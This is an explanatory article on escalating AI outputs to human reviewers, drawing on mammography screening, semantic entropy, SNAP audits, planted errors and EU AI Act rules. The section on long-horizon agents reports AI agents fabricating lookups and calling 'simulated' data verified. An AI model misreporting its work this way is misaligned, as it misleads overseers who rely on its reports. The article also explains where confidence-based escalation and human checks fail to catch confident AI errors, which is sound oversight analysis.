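The six cancers in the lowest group are only those that a single reader found, so there may have been more. Studies of interval cancers give some idea of what might be missed in low-scoring scans. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) reviewed 46 of them from screening with a layered form of mammography. An AI had scored 19 of the earlier scans 1–7 and another 10 scans 8–9, so 29 of the 46 would have had only one reader under the Swedish rule. The reviewers found no sign of cancer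 in 12 of the 19 lowest-scoring cases, even though they knew a cancer had followed. A second reader would have been little use for those 12, but might have helped with the other seven.

An AI can also flag the wrong part of a scan. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) describes 18 interval cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or markers left by a biopsy. A different AI rated eight of the scans low-risk and ten intermediate or elevated. It marked the cancer in only three of those ten. Many of the 18 cancers were found on more sensitive scans or as lumps, so some may have been invisible on the mammogram.

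These studies include only cancers that screening missed, so they can't show how often an AI gives a cancer a low score. The best test is probably one that Lång described to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The team is running the same AI on scans from the ordinary double-reading group, which should show how many low-scoring cancers two radiologists find when neither knows the score.

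Invasive lobular cancers may deserve special attention. With AI support, radiologists found fewer of them (31, compared with 40 without it) but more of nearly every other kind. The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that found no tendency for lobular cancers to get low scores. But these cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and if an AI did tend to give them low scores, a rule based on those scores would direct second readers away from them.

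### Escalating answers that vary

A language model doesn't usually come with a risk score, but there are ways to estimate how uncertain it is about an answer. One of the best known is *semantic entropy*, from Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
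2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which another model can judge.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Calculate the spread of the groups:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

H is 0 if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. A company could send an answer to a person whenever H is above a threshold, such as 1.

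In an invented example, a model works out how much notice the tenant must give under each of three tenancy agreements. It produces ten answers per agreement, and the right answer is 60 days for all three.

| Agreement | Ten answers | H | Sent to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "60 days" 6 times, "sixty days" 4 times | 0 | No |
| B | "14 days" twice, "two weeks" twice, "30 days" 3 times, "90 days" 3 times | 1.57 | Yes |
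| C | "30 days" 6 times, "thirty days" 4 times | 0 | No |

Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording, as with agreement A, from looking like uncertainty. The rule also catches the mistake in B. But it treats A and C the same, although every answer for C is wrong. Perhaps the model read a clause about the landlord's notice each time. Asking it 100 times instead of ten wouldn't help.

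Farquhar and colleagues state that they designed the method for arbitrary errors, where a model might give a different wrong answer next time, not for errors it makes consistently because of something it learned.

Later work suggests that consistent errors are a practical problem. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) found that models sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt, even though they could consistently answer the question correctly without the change. In Zietsman's code-review experiment, Claude defended the swapped fuel reserves in every run, so semantic entropy would have been zero. Asking a different model can expose such an error, unless that model makes it too.

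Escalating cases when the model's confidence is low is still useful if uncertain answers are wrong more often. But the better this rule works, the larger the share of the remaining errors in which the model was confident, and reviewers who see only escalated cases will never see those errors.

### Looking at work that nobody flagged

The simplest safeguard is to review a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If an office has 9,000 of them and 1% are wrong, reviewing 300 would turn up about three errors, assuming the reviewers catch every error in the sample. About 87 errors would remain, but the office could estimate the total from the sample and decide whether to change the rule.

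The United States does this on a large scale with food assistance. State auditors draw a random sample of households each month, recheck their files, interview them again and collect new information. The results show how much money each state has overpaid or underpaid. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used records from these audits to simulate ways of catching errors before payment. In one version, an AI flags specific discrepancies in a household's file, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, and a person checks each flag. In another, a statistical model ranks households by risk, and a person reviews the riskiest files without any flags. In the combined version, the AI's flags are checked first, followed by ordinary review of the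 unflagged files.

The table shows how many of 27 places with high error rates (26 states and the District of Columbia) could get below 6%.

| | AI flags alone | Risk ranking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions (AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect) | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of them | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags all of them | 21 | 25 | 27 |

Even an AI that flagged every detectable error would leave six places above the threshold. Some errors leave no trace in the file, for example when someone doesn't report a job. In Massachusetts, the simulated AI soon ran out of errors it could detect, while ordinary review could still bring the state below 6%. A fact missing from a clinical note poses a similar difficulty, but in that case the source document still contains the fact. Auditors can find facts missing from the file because they interview people and collect new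 information instead of only rereading it.

Ordinary review alone would be expensive. Where both approaches reached the target, risk ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. The combination also left a small gap, because reviewers did not search the rest of a file once it had a flag. When Chohlas-Wood let them search the unflagged parts, the District of Columbia also fell below the threshold, but costs usually rose elsewhere.

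None of this involved a real AI. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of the flags would be right, and that people would fix 80% of the real errors that were flagged but only half of the errors in an ordinary check. The exact numbers could easily change in practice, but the conclusion that flags alone leave a gap is more secure because it depends mostly on whether the evidence is in the file.

### Planting errors when real ones are rare

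Random audits work less well when errors are very rare. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found about one cancer per 5,000 scans scored 1–7. At that rate, a random sample of 300 such scans would contain no cancer about 94% of the time, so a clean audit would be almost uninformative.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

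A natural response is to plant known errors in the work, tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and remove the errors before they do any harm. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planting errors is also an efficient way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. A hospital could estimate how well radiologists read low-scoring scans by planting 100 cancers among them. A random audit might need 500,000 scans to include that many.

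The planted cancers would have to be ones the AI had scored low, or radiologists would notice that the score didn't fit. Old interval cancers that got low scores but look suspicious in hindsight, like the seven in the tomosynthesis review, would be good candidates. They would also be the cancers a single reader is most likely to miss.

Planting cancers is less certain to keep readers alert. Ordinary screening in Sweden finds about one cancer in 200 scans, and radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment missed 30% of the planted cancers when cancer was about as rare. A hospital might have to plant many before cancer stopped seeming rare, which would take up reading time and probably lead to more false alarms. Feedback could help even if it planted fewer. Feedback combined with rewards helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but participants weren't looking for something rare.

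Planted errors also test only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. An agency that planted mistyped wages in its files would learn nothing about how well its reviewers catch unreported jobs.

### Giving the whole case to a person or to the AI

Another option is to split the cases, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, so that either a radiologist or the AI decides most of them alone. In their study, updated in August 2026, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't help them on average, while the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did.

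The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain, a difference that matters for escalation but is hidden by the average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, though both came largely from the same X-ray. If a shadow looks like pneumonia to both a radiologist and an AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between the X-ray and a blood test.

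Assigning each mammogram to either the AI or a human reader, depending on what the AI predicts, avoids the mistakes people make when using an AI's advice. But it makes the AI's confident errors worse, because nobody checks the cases it decides alone.

In the Swedish study, screening would have missed cancers in six of the first 40,000 women in the AI group if no radiologist had read the scans with scores of 1–7. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that rate, finding each of those cancers took roughly 100 hours of a radiologist's time. A health service might reasonably decide to spend those hours on other patients, but it should recognize that screening would then miss some cancers.

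It is hard to say why radiologists did well with AI support in Sweden but gained nothing from it in Agarwal's experiment. The Swedish AI could mark a suspicious spot for a radiologist to examine, while the AI in Agarwal's experiment gave probabilities for various diseases on chest X-rays. The Swedish study also judged accuracy using biopsies and a cancer registry, while Agarwal and colleagues compared each reading with the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists. A hospital shouldn't assume that either result will apply to its own software.

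### Which checks reach errors in long tasks

An AI agent that works through dozens of steps needs an escalation rule during the task as well as at the end. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents to find where each error began and which checks could have caught it. In 68 of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

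| Check | Share of failed runs it would have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| An independent AI judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% | 11 |
| A written statement of the task and its limits | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% | 17 |
| A rule that stops a run when it makes no progress | 40% | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
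| Review by a person | 33% | 0 |

In 20 runs, a recorded source was the most direct check. Most of these involved fabrication, such as an agent reporting a lookup it never did. A rule against storing facts without a source would reject these fabrications however confident the agent was. A written task statement suits the ten runs where the error began with the way agents shared the task, typically because a managing agent passed on a garbled version of the question. Every later answer might then be consistent and well sourced but irrelevant to the original question.

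An alarm flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. An escalation rule therefore has to send the case to a person or system that will question that belief.

This is a useful overview of possible checks but weak evidence of how well they would work. Claude did all the annotation, Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check it, and nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place. An independent judge counts as "reaching" an error if it had access to the evidence, whether or not it would have noticed the error. Every run had failed, so the false-alarm rate can't be measured. The figure for people may be low partly because the recorded runs didn't involve any.

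### Two people and one machine match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act also sets a double-reading rule, for *remote biometric identification*, such as software that compares a face on a security camera with a database of photographs. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority.

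The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they say they are, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the Act's duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the amendment.

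Two people who review the same face-recognition match may not give independent opinions. The software searches for the most similar face it can find, so a false match will often be a person who closely resembles the suspect. If that resemblance fools both reviewers, the second review doesn't catch the error.

A radiologist who reads a mammogram after an AI may miss the same cancers the AI missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists acting as second readers after an AI missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Some of those 32 were presumably hard to see, so the overlap doesn't prove that the AI influenced the radiologists. In the other 13 cases, the AI had flagged the cancer and the radiologist wrongly dismissed it, which shows that the radiologists didn't always follow the AI.

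"Separately" should mean at least that neither reviewer sees the other's verdict first, which is stricter than double reading in Skåne. Both could still see the software's verdict. An agency could go further by showing each reviewer the camera image with several similar faces, in random order and without the software's ranking, and asking whether any of them match. Because two people can make the same mistake when comparing faces, it would be better still for one reviewer to compare them while the other looks for evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a train ticket or work rota that places the person in another city that day.
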